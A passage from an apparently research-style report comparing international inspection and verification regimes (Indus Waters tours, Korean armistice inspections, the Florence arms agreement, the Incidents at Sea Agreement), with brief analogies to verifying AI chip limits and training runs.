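The last instalment was due in 1969, so the later wars could not show whether payments would continue during fighting. The evidence on meetings is indirect. The Kashmir Monitor's *India-Pakistan begin Indus water talks* reports that the 2020 meeting, cancelled because of the coronavirus, was the first to be cancelled since the treaty began. If that is right, the commission met in both 1971 and 1999. But the 1971 war lasted only about two weeks, in December, and the fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir, ran from May to July 1999, so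 the yearly meetings could easily have taken place before or after the fighting.

There is thus no clear evidence of a tour during the fighting in any of the three wars. The commission resumed its work after the wars, whereas the grain inspectors searched ships during the fighting. The commission came closest to working during a war in 2002, when the two armies had mobilised along the border. The commissioners met in New Delhi from 28 May to 1 June, and India agreed to consider two tours that Pakistan had requested, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha.

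### Quarrels over dams on the Chenab

The commission first examines any question about what the treaty means or whether a state is following it. If the commissioners cannot agree on a technical matter, such as the size of a reservoir, it goes to a neutral expert, usually an engineer. Other disputes go to a court of arbitration.

In August 2018 the commissioners discussed two dams in Indian-administered Kashmir, Pakal Dul and Lower Kalnai, whose designs Pakistan wanted India to change. They agreed that Pakistani experts would visit the sites. India scheduled the visit for September, then for October, and then postponed it again because of local elections, according to Arab News' *Pakistan, India to resume water talks today*. The treaty already required the tour, but when India consented in January 2019, Pakistan's government called it "a major breakthrough" (Press Information Department (2019)).

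Officials of both countries toured the two sites at the end of that month, along with Ratle, a third project on the Chenab, as Business Standard's *Pakistan concludes Indus Waters inspection* reported. The visit let Pakistan's engineers see the works, but Pakistan was still objecting to Pakal Dul and Lower Kalnai when the commission met in March 2021, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *116th meeting of the India Pakistan Permanent Indus Commission*. An inspection can show whether a dam matches its drawings, but the two governments disagreed about whether the drawings complied with the treaty, which was a question for the higher stages of the treaty's dispute process.

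India then sought a neutral expert to rule on the disputed designs, while Pakistan sought a court of arbitration. In October 2022 the World Bank appointed both the expert, Michel Lino, and the court's chairman, Sean Murphy. India has never accepted the court, arguing that its creation breached the treaty. In July 2024 Shah told the court that general tours had become far less frequent and that India was failing to arrange the special tours Pakistan requested. India did not take part in the case to answer these claims, but the four-year gap in tours supports the claim that general tours had become less frequent.

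### The treaty "in abeyance"

India had already decided in 2016 to suspend the commission until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism, according to The Express Tribune's *Implications of the latest Indian moves on the Indus Waters Treaty*, but the commissioners were meeting again by 2018.

In April 2025 attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. As a penalty for the attack, India announced that it would hold the whole treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism", as quoted in Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court’s supplemental award in Indus Waters case*. The suspension came before the brief armed conflict in May.

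The court of arbitration ruled in June 2025 that India could not suspend the treaty on its own. It took up the question again at a three-day hearing in April 2026, which India did not attend, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 31 August it held that India remained bound by the treaty and ordered limits on construction at Ratle until the neutral expert gives a final decision, expected in July 2027, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). India replied the same day that the court was "illegally constituted" and that the abeyance remained in force, ThePrint reported. Its terms had not changed by October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

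No commission tour appears to have taken place in 2026. The neutral expert is still at work, and in July 2026 the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) announced terms for a modelling exercise, but this cannot replace a site visit. Pakistan now has a ruling that limits work at Ratle, but in practice it cannot send its engineers there to check whether India is complying.

### Why it lasted so long

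World Bank money is a good explanation for why India paid its instalment in 1965. Rao told parliament that India could not let itself become a defaulter, because the Bank had lent it money and helped it get aid from other countries. Withholding the instalment would not have stopped Pakistan's canals, since the Bank was giving Pakistan 600 to 700 million rupees a year and India's share was only about 80 million. This incentive faded once the canals were built. According to The Express Tribune, the Bank now only makes appointments and pays the neutral expert from trust funds that India and Pakistan supplied. It therefore has much less leverage, and money does little to explain why the commissioners still met in 2002.

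Geography helped because the treaty divided the rivers between the two countries instead of sharing each one. After the transition, India no longer had to release eastern water to Pakistani canals every season and could develop those rivers for itself. By 1965 it was using about 19 million acre-feet of water, compared with 8 million before partition, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of Water Supply to Pakistan under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965). However, India is upstream on the rivers that Pakistan depends on, so Pakistan has more to learn from the tours and more to lose when they stop. This made suspending the tours a tempting penalty for India.

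The commissioners were engineers, and their advisers came from water and power agencies. They could discuss gates and flows without first settling who owned Kashmir. Pakistan's commissioner said in 2014, after a visit to India, that data sharing had improved in recent years (Dialogue Earth's *“Scrapping water treaty is no solution”, says Pakistan’s Indus waters commissioner*). But the commissioners needed their governments' permission to cross the border. They agreed on a tour in 2018, but it took five months to happen.

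The information's low military value probably mattered at least as much. River works had military uses, as the pillboxes beside the Ichhogil canal showed, but the height of a spillway reveals little about an army, so India could let Pakistani engineers in with little risk to its security. Pakistan had no comparable secrets to withhold in return when India stopped the tours.

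## Inspectors after a ceasefire: Korea and Bosnia

Unlike the engineers on the Indus, who checked dams, the inspectors in Korea after 1953 and in the former Yugoslavia after 1995 had to check armies that had stopped fighting only weeks or months before. The Korean inspections were failing by the end of their first year and ended in less than three years. Bosnia and its neighbours were still inspecting each other's tanks and guns almost thirty years after the inspections there began.

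### The ban on reinforcement in Korea

An armistice stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953. The commander of the UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, signed for one side, and the commanders of the North Korean army and China's "People's Volunteers" signed for the other. South Korea refused to sign because its government thought the armistice would make the country's division permanent. A United Nations document described a ban on reinforcements, checked by inspectors, as one of the safeguards against new fighting.

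Paragraph 13 of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) barred both sides from adding troops or weapons in Korea. Under 13(c), each side could replace its soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month. Under 13(d), it could replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that had been lost or used up, but only "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type". It also had to report every shipment and explain what had happened to the old item.

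Troops and weapons could enter only through ten "ports of entry", five on each side, some of which were airfields or railway stations. During the armistice talks, the UN side had proposed letting neutral teams inspect any place in Korea. The northern side refused, and each side then chose its own five ports, according to *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009).

A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission carried out the inspections. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea. Ten of the commission's teams were stationed at the ports and ten were mobile. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries.

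Either side could ask for a mobile team to investigate a suspected violation elsewhere, a form of challenge inspection. The text also contained a simple rule of managed access, under which inspectors could check that no extra weapons were arriving but could not examine a weapon's secret design.

### Joint observer teams along the ceasefire line

Officers of the two warring sides inspected together only in the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide along the ceasefire line, and in the Han River estuary. A separate body, the Military Armistice Commission, ran these inspections and had five officers from each side and no chairman. Its ten joint observer teams had four to six officers each, half from each side. Either side's senior member on the commission could send a team without the other side's consent.

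The teams often couldn't agree on what happened. After a shooting between police across the line in September 1956, the investigation ended with each side blaming the other. Swedish officers reported that in 1958 and early 1959 the teams investigated a violent incident about once a month, usually without result because the northern members denied obvious facts. When a northern guard shot his superior and fled south in October 1958, the North refused a joint investigation.

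The teams worked better when both sides wanted the same thing. Sixty-five guards from the UN side crossed the line by mistake in 1953 and 1954, and the joint observer teams held meetings that got them home within three or four days.

### Ports with nothing to inspect

In the North, the neutral teams had to announce visits to railway stations one or two hours in advance. The stations were usually empty when the teams arrived, although the head of the Swiss delegation reported heavy rail traffic before and after the visits. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, trains went through a looping tunnel before they reached the inspectors, and anyone could have unloaded weapons on the way. Time magazine reported in 1955 that a new branch line bypassed the checkpoint at Sinuiju. Mines closed the harbours at Chongjin and Hungnam, which had no traffic in the first months.

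The list of ports of entry omitted Nampo, the North's main port, and the airport at Pyongyang. Gottfried Weilenmann, a Swiss member of the commission, later estimated that more than 99 per cent of the land border and coastline was outside the control of the ten port teams. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites on each side.

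The southern ports were much busier. At Pusan alone, 80 tonnes of goods arrived every day, so the teams relied on the UN Command's paperwork and random checks. Grafström complained in November 1953 that the UN Command was careless about reporting its weapons shipments. From April 1954, the UN Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. Inspectors no longer saw original documents and had to apply before visiting.

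By 1956 an inspection in the South could consist of a helicopter ride with the windows covered. Fritz Real, the head of the Swiss delegation, described how an American officer opened the door slightly when they were over the harbour so that the inspectors could look at the wharves, then closed it again before the helicopter flew back.

The two sides' reports differed greatly. By the UN Command's count, it had filed 1,969 reports on combat material by June 1955, while the northern side had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. American intelligence believed in 1955 that the North had moved in more than 400 aircraft. In the armistice's first year, the UN Command reported 287,343 soldiers arriving and the northern side reported 12,748. The gap in troop figures is weaker evidence of cheating than the missing aircraft reports, because North Korean soldiers were already at home and did not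 need to rotate in and out of the country.

### Two votes against two

On 12 October 1953, the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that the North had brought in jet fighters in containers since the armistice. The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send anyone. When a team arrived, the Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged aircraft, but the airfield's commander wouldn't let them look closely or read the flight logs. The team later went over the whole airfield, still without examining an aircraft or a log, and found nothing. The commission could not agree on a report.

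The logs were important because the armistice had not required either side to declare what weapons it already had. A jet that arrived in June was legal, while an identical jet that arrived in August was probably a violation. The same gap led to a dispute in the South, at Pusan, where a Swedish officer found 318 crates containing 106 grenade throwers that the UN Command had not reported. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that the crates had arrived before the armistice, but the Poles and Czechoslovaks disagreed, and again there was no joint report.

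Between late November 1953 and mid-February 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations blocked six UN Command requests for mobile inspections in the North. The votes were tied two to two, and nobody could break the tie. On 12 February the northern side announced that it would no longer allow investigations "based on defamatory accusations". Paul Mohn, a Swedish general on the commission, asked whether a side now had to admit a violation before a team could investigate it.

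The Swedes and Swiss could block inspections too. In November 1956, the North shot down a South Korean fighter that had crossed the line and asked for a mobile team to establish that it had been armed. Poland and Czechoslovakia voted for the inspection, but Sweden and Switzerland voted against it. Jonsson finds that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers sided with the North, but considers it almost impossible to prove that their Swedish and Swiss colleagues were objective.

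The UN Command also thought the commission was helping its enemies spy. Polish officers photographed warships at Pusan, and the port teams received copies of the UN Command's documents on imports and exports. A Swiss member reported in February 1954 that the Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted papers on all shipments, including goods unrelated to weapons. The UN Command was therefore revealing a good deal about its own supplies while learning almost nothing about the North's.

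### The end of inspection, 1956–57

In April 1954 the Swiss government, with Sweden's agreement, asked the United States and China whether they could dissolve the commission. The Americans were in favour, but China wanted to keep the commission. Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, called it "an island of contacts in a sea without contacts". That August, South Korea's government organised large demonstrations against the inspectors, during which unknown people fired at the Czechoslovak delegation in Pusan. In 1955 the commission withdrew its teams from four of the ten ports.

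On 31 May 1956, the American general Robert Gard told the Military Armistice Commission that the UN Command was suspending inspections in the South. By 12 June, all the neutral teams, including those in the North, had moved to Panmunjom in the demilitarised zone. The UN Command said it had kept to the armistice while the North smuggled in weapons and obstructed inspectors with Polish and Czechoslovak help. In a report quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, it called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had failed to keep its side of a contract.

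The northern side replied that it had obeyed the armistice and that the South had obstructed the teams in order to rearm. It also argued that neither side could change the text alone, since paragraphs 61 and 62 required mutual agreement. It accepted the withdrawal as a temporary measure and wanted the commission to keep its right to send teams back to the ports, but the UN Command never let them return.

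A year later, on 21 June 1957, Major General Homer Litzenberg announced at Panmunjom that the UN Command no longer felt bound by 13(d), as Time's *KOREA* reported. The Command said it would ignore the limit on weapons until the military balance had been restored and the North showed that it would comply. The northern side accused the Command of planning to "turn South Korea into an American base of atomic warfare", according to a second US State Department *Editorial Note*. By February 1958, Honest John missiles and artillery that could fire nuclear shells were on public display near Seoul.

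The UN Command's account explains more convincingly how inspection failed, because the North obstructed the teams from their first weeks, several months before the South imposed similar restrictions. The northern account better explains why the UN Command gave up paragraph 13(d). In January 1955 its commander had proposed cancelling the paragraph, and American officials then struggled to find enough proof of northern violations to justify doing so. Both sides wanted to rearm, and the UN Command could not replace its ageing weapons with better ones without breaking the armistice.

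The commission continued without inspecting anything. Its weekly meetings lasted two to four minutes, and the Swedish delegation shrank from 75 people in 1953 to nine in 1959. Swedish officers reported that both sides still valued the commission as a sign that the armistice was in force.

### The Florence agreement

The Dayton accords, which ended the Bosnian war in late 1995, included an annex called the *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*. It required the parties to begin talks within 30 days on limiting weapons. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) oversaw the talks.

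Five parties signed the resulting agreement in Florence on 14 June 1996: Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two entities within Bosnia that still had separate armies, the Federation and the Republika Srpska. The negotiators copied much of the design from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (Konstanty and Schreiber 2006), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries had signed in 1990.

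The agreement capped the number of weapons in five categories. The table uses figures from Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*.

| Weapon | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Bosnia: Federation | Bosnia: Republika Srpska | Bosnia: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,025 | 410 | 273 | 137 | 410 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 850 | 340 | 227 | 113 | 340 |
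| Artillery over 75 mm | 3,750 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Combat aircraft | 155 | 62 | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 21 |

The ceilings for Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia followed a ratio of 5:2:2. Within Bosnia, the Federation could have twice as many weapons as the Republika Srpska. A party could replace an old tank with a much better one, as long as its total stayed under the ceiling.

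By 15 December every year, each party gives the others an account of its forces, including their organisation, the number of people serving in them and the location of weapons subject to limits. Inspectors can then visit a declared site and compare what they find with the figures.

Each party must accept a number of inspections equal to 15 per cent of its "objects of inspection", meaning the military units, stores and destruction sites covered by the agreement. A party with 40 of them would receive six inspections a year. If the inspectors chose at random, each of the 40 would have a slightly better than even chance of being inspected within five years.

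The inspecting party chooses which declared site to inspect and can keep its choice secret until its team has entered the country. The host must accept inspections of declared sites but can refuse them at undeclared sites, which are therefore an obvious hiding place.

The parties carry out these inspections on each other, although in the early years OSCE assistants went along and helped settle uncertainties about the rules. A representative of the OSCE's chairman also brokered agreement when the parties disagreed.

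### Weapons destroyed and inspections completed

The parties had cut their weapons below the ceilings by November 1997. They have destroyed more than 10,000 weapons since signing, including some that they gave up voluntarily. Djokic gives two OSCE counts of inspections. The first, 129, appears alongside the destruction figures and probably refers to checks on that work. The second is at least 817 inspections of units and sites between 1997 and 2023. The yearly number has fallen because the armies have shrunk and have fewer places to inspect. The parties planned 13 inspections for 2024.

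Yugoslavia suspended its participation in the spring of 1999, when NATO was bombing it, but resumed soon after. Bosnia's two armies merged under a 2005 law, and Montenegro joined as a separate party in 2007 after becoming independent.

Between 2011 and 2015, the OSCE handed the agreement over to the four remaining parties. An amendment signed in 2014 abolished the chairman's representative and replaced the OSCE's assistants with guest observers, who watch inspections but have no active role. The parties now settle disagreements themselves in a commission that meets twice a year and decides by consensus. The OSCE still stores the records and helps organise the meetings.

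Officials Djokic interviewed described the inspections as smooth and uncontested. Many of the officers and diplomats have worked together for years, and since 2001 inspectors from all the parties have trained on the same courses. Politicians mostly don't interfere. One interviewee said that leaders keep quiet about the inspections to avoid scaring the public with the idea of foreign soldiers checking the country's weapons.

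This obscurity has protected the inspections from nationalist politics, but it also means they do little to reassure the public. The inspections also do not cover everything that might matter in a new conflict. The parties have not agreed whether armed drones count as combat aircraft, and most armoured vehicles belonging to Bosnia's police forces fall outside the agreement.

### Why Korea failed and Bosnia lasted

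The political settlement mattered more than the military outcome, which explains little by itself because neither war ended with one side conquering the other. Dayton established Bosnia as a single state with two entities, and the Florence agreement was part of that peace. In Korea, two governments each claimed the whole country. A 1954 conference in Geneva failed to agree on elections or the withdrawal of foreign troops, so both sides had to prepare for another war.

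Both places had large foreign armies, but the ones in Korea belonged to the warring sides. About 200,000 Chinese soldiers stayed in the North until 1958, and American forces remained in the South. In Bosnia, a NATO-led force of around 60,000 arrived to enforce the peace, which made it riskier for either entity's army to start fighting again or hide its weapons. The force probably helped the inspections begin. It explains less well why they continued, because NATO handed its main peacekeeping role to a smaller EU force in 2004, and Croatia and Serbia, where the force had no such role, also kept inspecting each other.

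The make-up of the Korean teams caused many of the split votes, but adding a fifth neutral country would not have solved the problem. It could have voted to send a team to Uiju, but it could not have made the airfield's commander hand over the flight logs. The Florence parties avoided such votes by giving each state its own right to inspect. Croatian officers could visit a Serbian base without a Serbian vote and report what they saw to their own government. The grain inspectors in Istanbul, by contrast, needed every delegation's cooperation.

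The inspectors' task made an even clearer difference. The Korean teams were supposed to watch the flow of new weapons through ten places, without knowing how many weapons either side already had. A smuggler could avoid them just by using another road. The Florence inspectors check the stock of weapons against a declaration and a ceiling. A tank has to be kept somewhere after it enters the country, so inspectors can still find it years later, provided they can get to the right place. A limit on new AI chips would have the same weakness as the Korean inspections if nobody had counted the chips already in use.

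The replacement rule also made the Korean ban harder to keep, because new models of aircraft and artillery were bound to appear and 13(d) gave neither side a legal way to buy them. Croatia and Serbia, by contrast, can modernise their forces without leaving the Florence agreement.

However, the Florence agreement has had an easier test than the armistice in Korea. All the parties' holdings have stayed well below the ceilings, and Djokic cannot tell whether this is because of the agreement or because their military budgets are small. No party has yet had to choose between keeping the limits and building the army it wanted. Both sides in Korea faced that choice within a few years and rearmed.

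## The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulates how warships and military aircraft behave when they meet outside territorial waters. Unlike the Florence agreement, which limits how many tanks each side may have, it sets no limits on the number of ships or weapons. It has no inspectors. Each side judges the other's compliance from what its own crews record, and the two navies discuss violations at a yearly meeting. They can manage without inspectors because most violations involve doing something dangerous close to the other side's ship, where its crew can see it. If one side ran a forbidden training run in a closed data centre, nobody from the other side would be there to see it.

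### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy, until then mostly a coastal force, began following American carriers around the world. The historian David Winkler described these encounters in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet ships aimed weapons at the carrier groups, cut across their path, fired flares and dazzled crews with searchlights. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, had joined in as a destroyer captain in 1962 and called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

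On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began shadowing the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan, and American destroyers kept moving to block it. The USS *Walker* took over the blocking the next morning. According to one observer's count in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), the Soviet ship came within 100 yards of the *Walker* fourteen times in two hours. The two ships then scraped along each other for about a minute. A day later the *Walker* collided with a second Soviet destroyer, which left a small hole above the waterline in each ship.

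Each side thought the other had caused the collision on purpose. The *Walker*'s captain noted that the second destroyer had signalled a long accusation within two minutes of the collision, as if someone had written it beforehand. The Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, said the *Walker* had lowered its fenders before the collision. The US Navy also seems to have misidentified the first destroyer. In *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, Streifer and Sabitov (2020) use the Soviet captain's memoir to argue that it was the *Veskii*, not the *Besslednyi*. The House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, suggested letting American captains use their weapons.

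The United States proposed talks in April 1968. Moscow accepted on 10 November 1970, the day after one of its destroyers cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* and two Soviet sailors died in the collision. Winkler doubts that the collision prompted the decision, since no government bureaucracy moves that fast. A Soviet captain gave another reason during the negotiations, after an American noticed a young Soviet commander's hands shaking at a reception. The Soviet navy had expanded so quickly that officers in their early thirties commanded missile ships, and their superiors worried about their maturity and ship handling.

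According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs did most of the negotiating, in two nine-day sessions and away from political attention. Gorshkov and the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

### What the rules say and leave out

A summary by the Federation of American Scientists lists the main rules. Captains must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping areas. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

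Captains also have to signal what they are doing. The two navies added their own signals to the international code, including one that means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

The text does not define a "safe distance" in metres. The Soviet delegation pressed for fixed limits, but the Americans refused because these would have hindered their intelligence gathering. They also worried about setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. The Soviets signed anyway and proposed fixed limits again at later meetings. Some American participants came to think the proposal had been a sincere attempt to make encounters safer.

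A fixed distance limit would have made many violations easy to prove. Without one, officers have to argue about whether a particular approach was safe, so the agreement depends heavily on their willingness to discuss it honestly.

### Attachés, evidence and the yearly review

An American complaint starts with a report from the fleet. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) requires commands to report violations within 15 days. When a command reports an encounter with Russian forces under the navy's rules on photographs and other visual records, it must also check whether the encounter violated the agreement. An encounter that looked "safe and professional" may still have broken a rule. Naval staff in Washington then decide what to raise with the other side.

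Complaints go through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at its country's embassy. The two sides discuss whatever still needs discussion at a yearly review, which alternates between the two countries. No third party attends to settle disagreements, and there are no penalties.

Film and ships' logs can narrow a dispute, though they don't always end it. The *Veskii*'s captain said that American officials dropped their complaints about the 1967 collision after seeing Soviet film of it, but American publications blamed the Soviet ship.

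Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American delegation at the first review, in May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), he told his delegation to show no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians could be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had gone missing on the way. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man. The meeting led to a protocol in which both sides promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

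The reviews were private, which made it easier to admit fault. Winkler recalled in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the US Navy had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss there. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. The diplomat thought this was unheard of in arms control talks. The Soviet navy also had its own reason to protect the meetings, because no other branch of the Soviet forces had such a relationship with its American counterpart.

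### The USS *Harlan County*, 1980

In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and that navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

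The next review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and one of his vice admirals asked the Pentagon for a 90-day delay. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union might call the delay a breach and demand a new negotiation. He added that the review existed so each side could seek redress for violations. The Pentagon didn't approve the delay, and the American delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents there.

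The Americans showed their displeasure over Afghanistan by declining the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The two navies kept the details of the reviews private, so the *Harlan County* case shows how they handled a complaint but not whether the complaint worked. The outcome of a dispute three years later is clearer. In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, and the Soviet navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships trying to recover the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. An American admiral, Ronald Kurth, recalled that Soviet officers discussed their conduct "very openly" at the 1984 review.

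### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Winkler writes that the number of incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first ten years. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the number was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Neither gives yearly totals, so their statements don't show how large the fall was or exactly when it happened.

Even a precise count would not prove that the agreement caused the decline. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents had already fallen sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before the two sides had agreed to talk. They rose again in 1970, beginning with a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships. US–Soviet relations were also improving when the agreement took effect. How often the fleets met changed too. Winkler's doctoral thesis, *Cold War at sea*,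 describes several quiet years before a change in American strategy brought the ships together more often.

Counts also depend on what crews report and what governments publish. The US Navy issued its 2022 order because its own fleet was underreporting, which it said weakened the American position at the reviews. A 1989 study cited by Streifer and Sabitov listed 1,276 accidents in the world's major navies since 1945, nearly 800 of them involving American ships. The study cautioned that hundreds of Soviet accidents were missing because of secrecy.

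Changes in particular practices are better evidence. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained at a review about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. Lehman was defending his navy's agreement, but his administration had little wish to flatter Moscow. His account also fits what happened after the KAL 007 protest.

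### Crises and the Black Sea collisions

The agreement's first major test came during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. According to Winkler's thesis, it passed. In the 1980s the reviews became the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers also used them to raise other concerns. Politics still had some effect on the reviews. In 1985 the US Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed that year's review from May to November over the killing of an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany.

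The agreement could not settle a dispute over where American ships could legally sail. In March 1986 the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* spent about two hours in Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert what the United States considered a legal right of "innocent passage", the right of a foreign ship to cross another state's territorial waters peacefully. When they returned in February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. The agreement covers only waters outside the territorial sea, and film of the collision could not establish whose reading of the law was correct. Similarly, a site visit could not settle what the treaty between India and Pakistan allowed them to do with their dams. Washington and Moscow ended their dispute in 1989 with a joint statement that ships need no permission for innocent passage.

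The agreement has outlasted the Soviet Union. American and Russian officers reviewed it in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). It was still in force in late 2023, well into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

### The US–China versions

The United States and China borrowed much of this design for their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, which provides for regular confidential talks between the two militaries. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase was associated with the Cold War. The text had no signalling system and none of the detailed rules in the 1972 agreement.

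Later documents filled most of these gaps. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao reaffirmed a voluntary code of signals for unexpected encounters. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for ships, which discourage simulated attacks in language taken from the 1972 agreement. They added rules for aircraft ten months later.

The talks have been easy to interrupt. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the fighter's pilot, and military contacts then stopped for more than a year. China broke off the maritime talks again in 2022, and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden in November 2023. According to the Institute of Regional Studies, no meetings took place between December 2021 and April 2024.

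The two militaries have since met regularly. They held a working group and the annual full session in Qingdao in November 2024 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024) and met twice in 2025. They met again in Honolulu on 28–29 May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026) and reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules (The Standard, *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*). The Chinese navy called the exchanges "candid and constructive" but repeated its objection to operations carried out in the name of freedom of navigation (Reuters, *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says*, 2026).

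### Why the form has worked less well with China

That objection concerns the exclusive economic zone, which stretches up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast. The United States and most other states treat it as international waters for military purposes. China says it can restrict foreign military activity there, so the two countries have an ongoing dispute similar to the one in the Black Sea. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the American survey ship *Impeccable* 75 miles south of Hainan Island, and a man on one of them tried to snag the American ship's sonar equipment with a grappling hook.

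Redden and Saunders argue that China makes these encounters riskier to discourage American surveillance. Rules that made the encounters safer would defeat this purpose. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but "we care about national security more".

Soviet harassment had political aims too, but by 1970 Moscow had more reason to stop. A collision might have led to nuclear war, and Soviet spy ships off the American coasts were as exposed to harassment as American ones near the Soviet Union. Relations were also improving. Redden and Saunders found all three pressures too weak between the United States and China in 2012. They thought this could change over 10 to 15 years as the Chinese navy operated further from home, but Winkler was still describing confrontations in late 2023.

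Winkler adds two explanations. Each side now often learns of an alleged offence through social media, which makes it much harder to admit fault quietly. He also thinks the 1972 agreement carried more weight because its signatories acted for their heads of government, while the Chinese agreements are only between defence ministries. He suggests a new agreement signed on behalf of the heads of government. Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, argues against one and quotes a head of the US Navy who said that the two countries already had such an agreement, "called the rules of the road."

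Redden and Saunders have the stronger explanation for the confrontations themselves. They point out that Chinese and American ships behaved professionally towards each other on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, where the navies and the agreements were the same but China had no claim to the waters. Having a higher office sign the agreement would not remove China's claims in the waters where the confrontations occur, but it might make the talks harder to cancel. That would also matter for any US–China channel for AI incidents.

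## Inspectors at missile sites: from the INF Treaty to New START

Cold War navies could watch each other without inspectors because their ships met in the open. Missiles were kept in silos, sheds and railway wagons on guarded land, so counting them exactly required letting in the other side's officers. Moscow rejected such inspections for decades, then accepted them within about two years.

### Why Moscow refused, then agreed

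The Soviet Union had not always opposed inspection. In *Verification*, the Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov (1990) write that Moscow proposed on-site inspections in a draft disarmament treaty in March 1928. At that time, the United States would not tolerate foreign inspectors.

After 1945 the two countries swapped positions. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would gather intelligence while nobody disarmed. A list of Soviet strategic sites would also have helped American planners aim a first strike. Moscow therefore insisted that disarmament come before inspection. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that this distrust grew into "a stable bias against on-site inspection".

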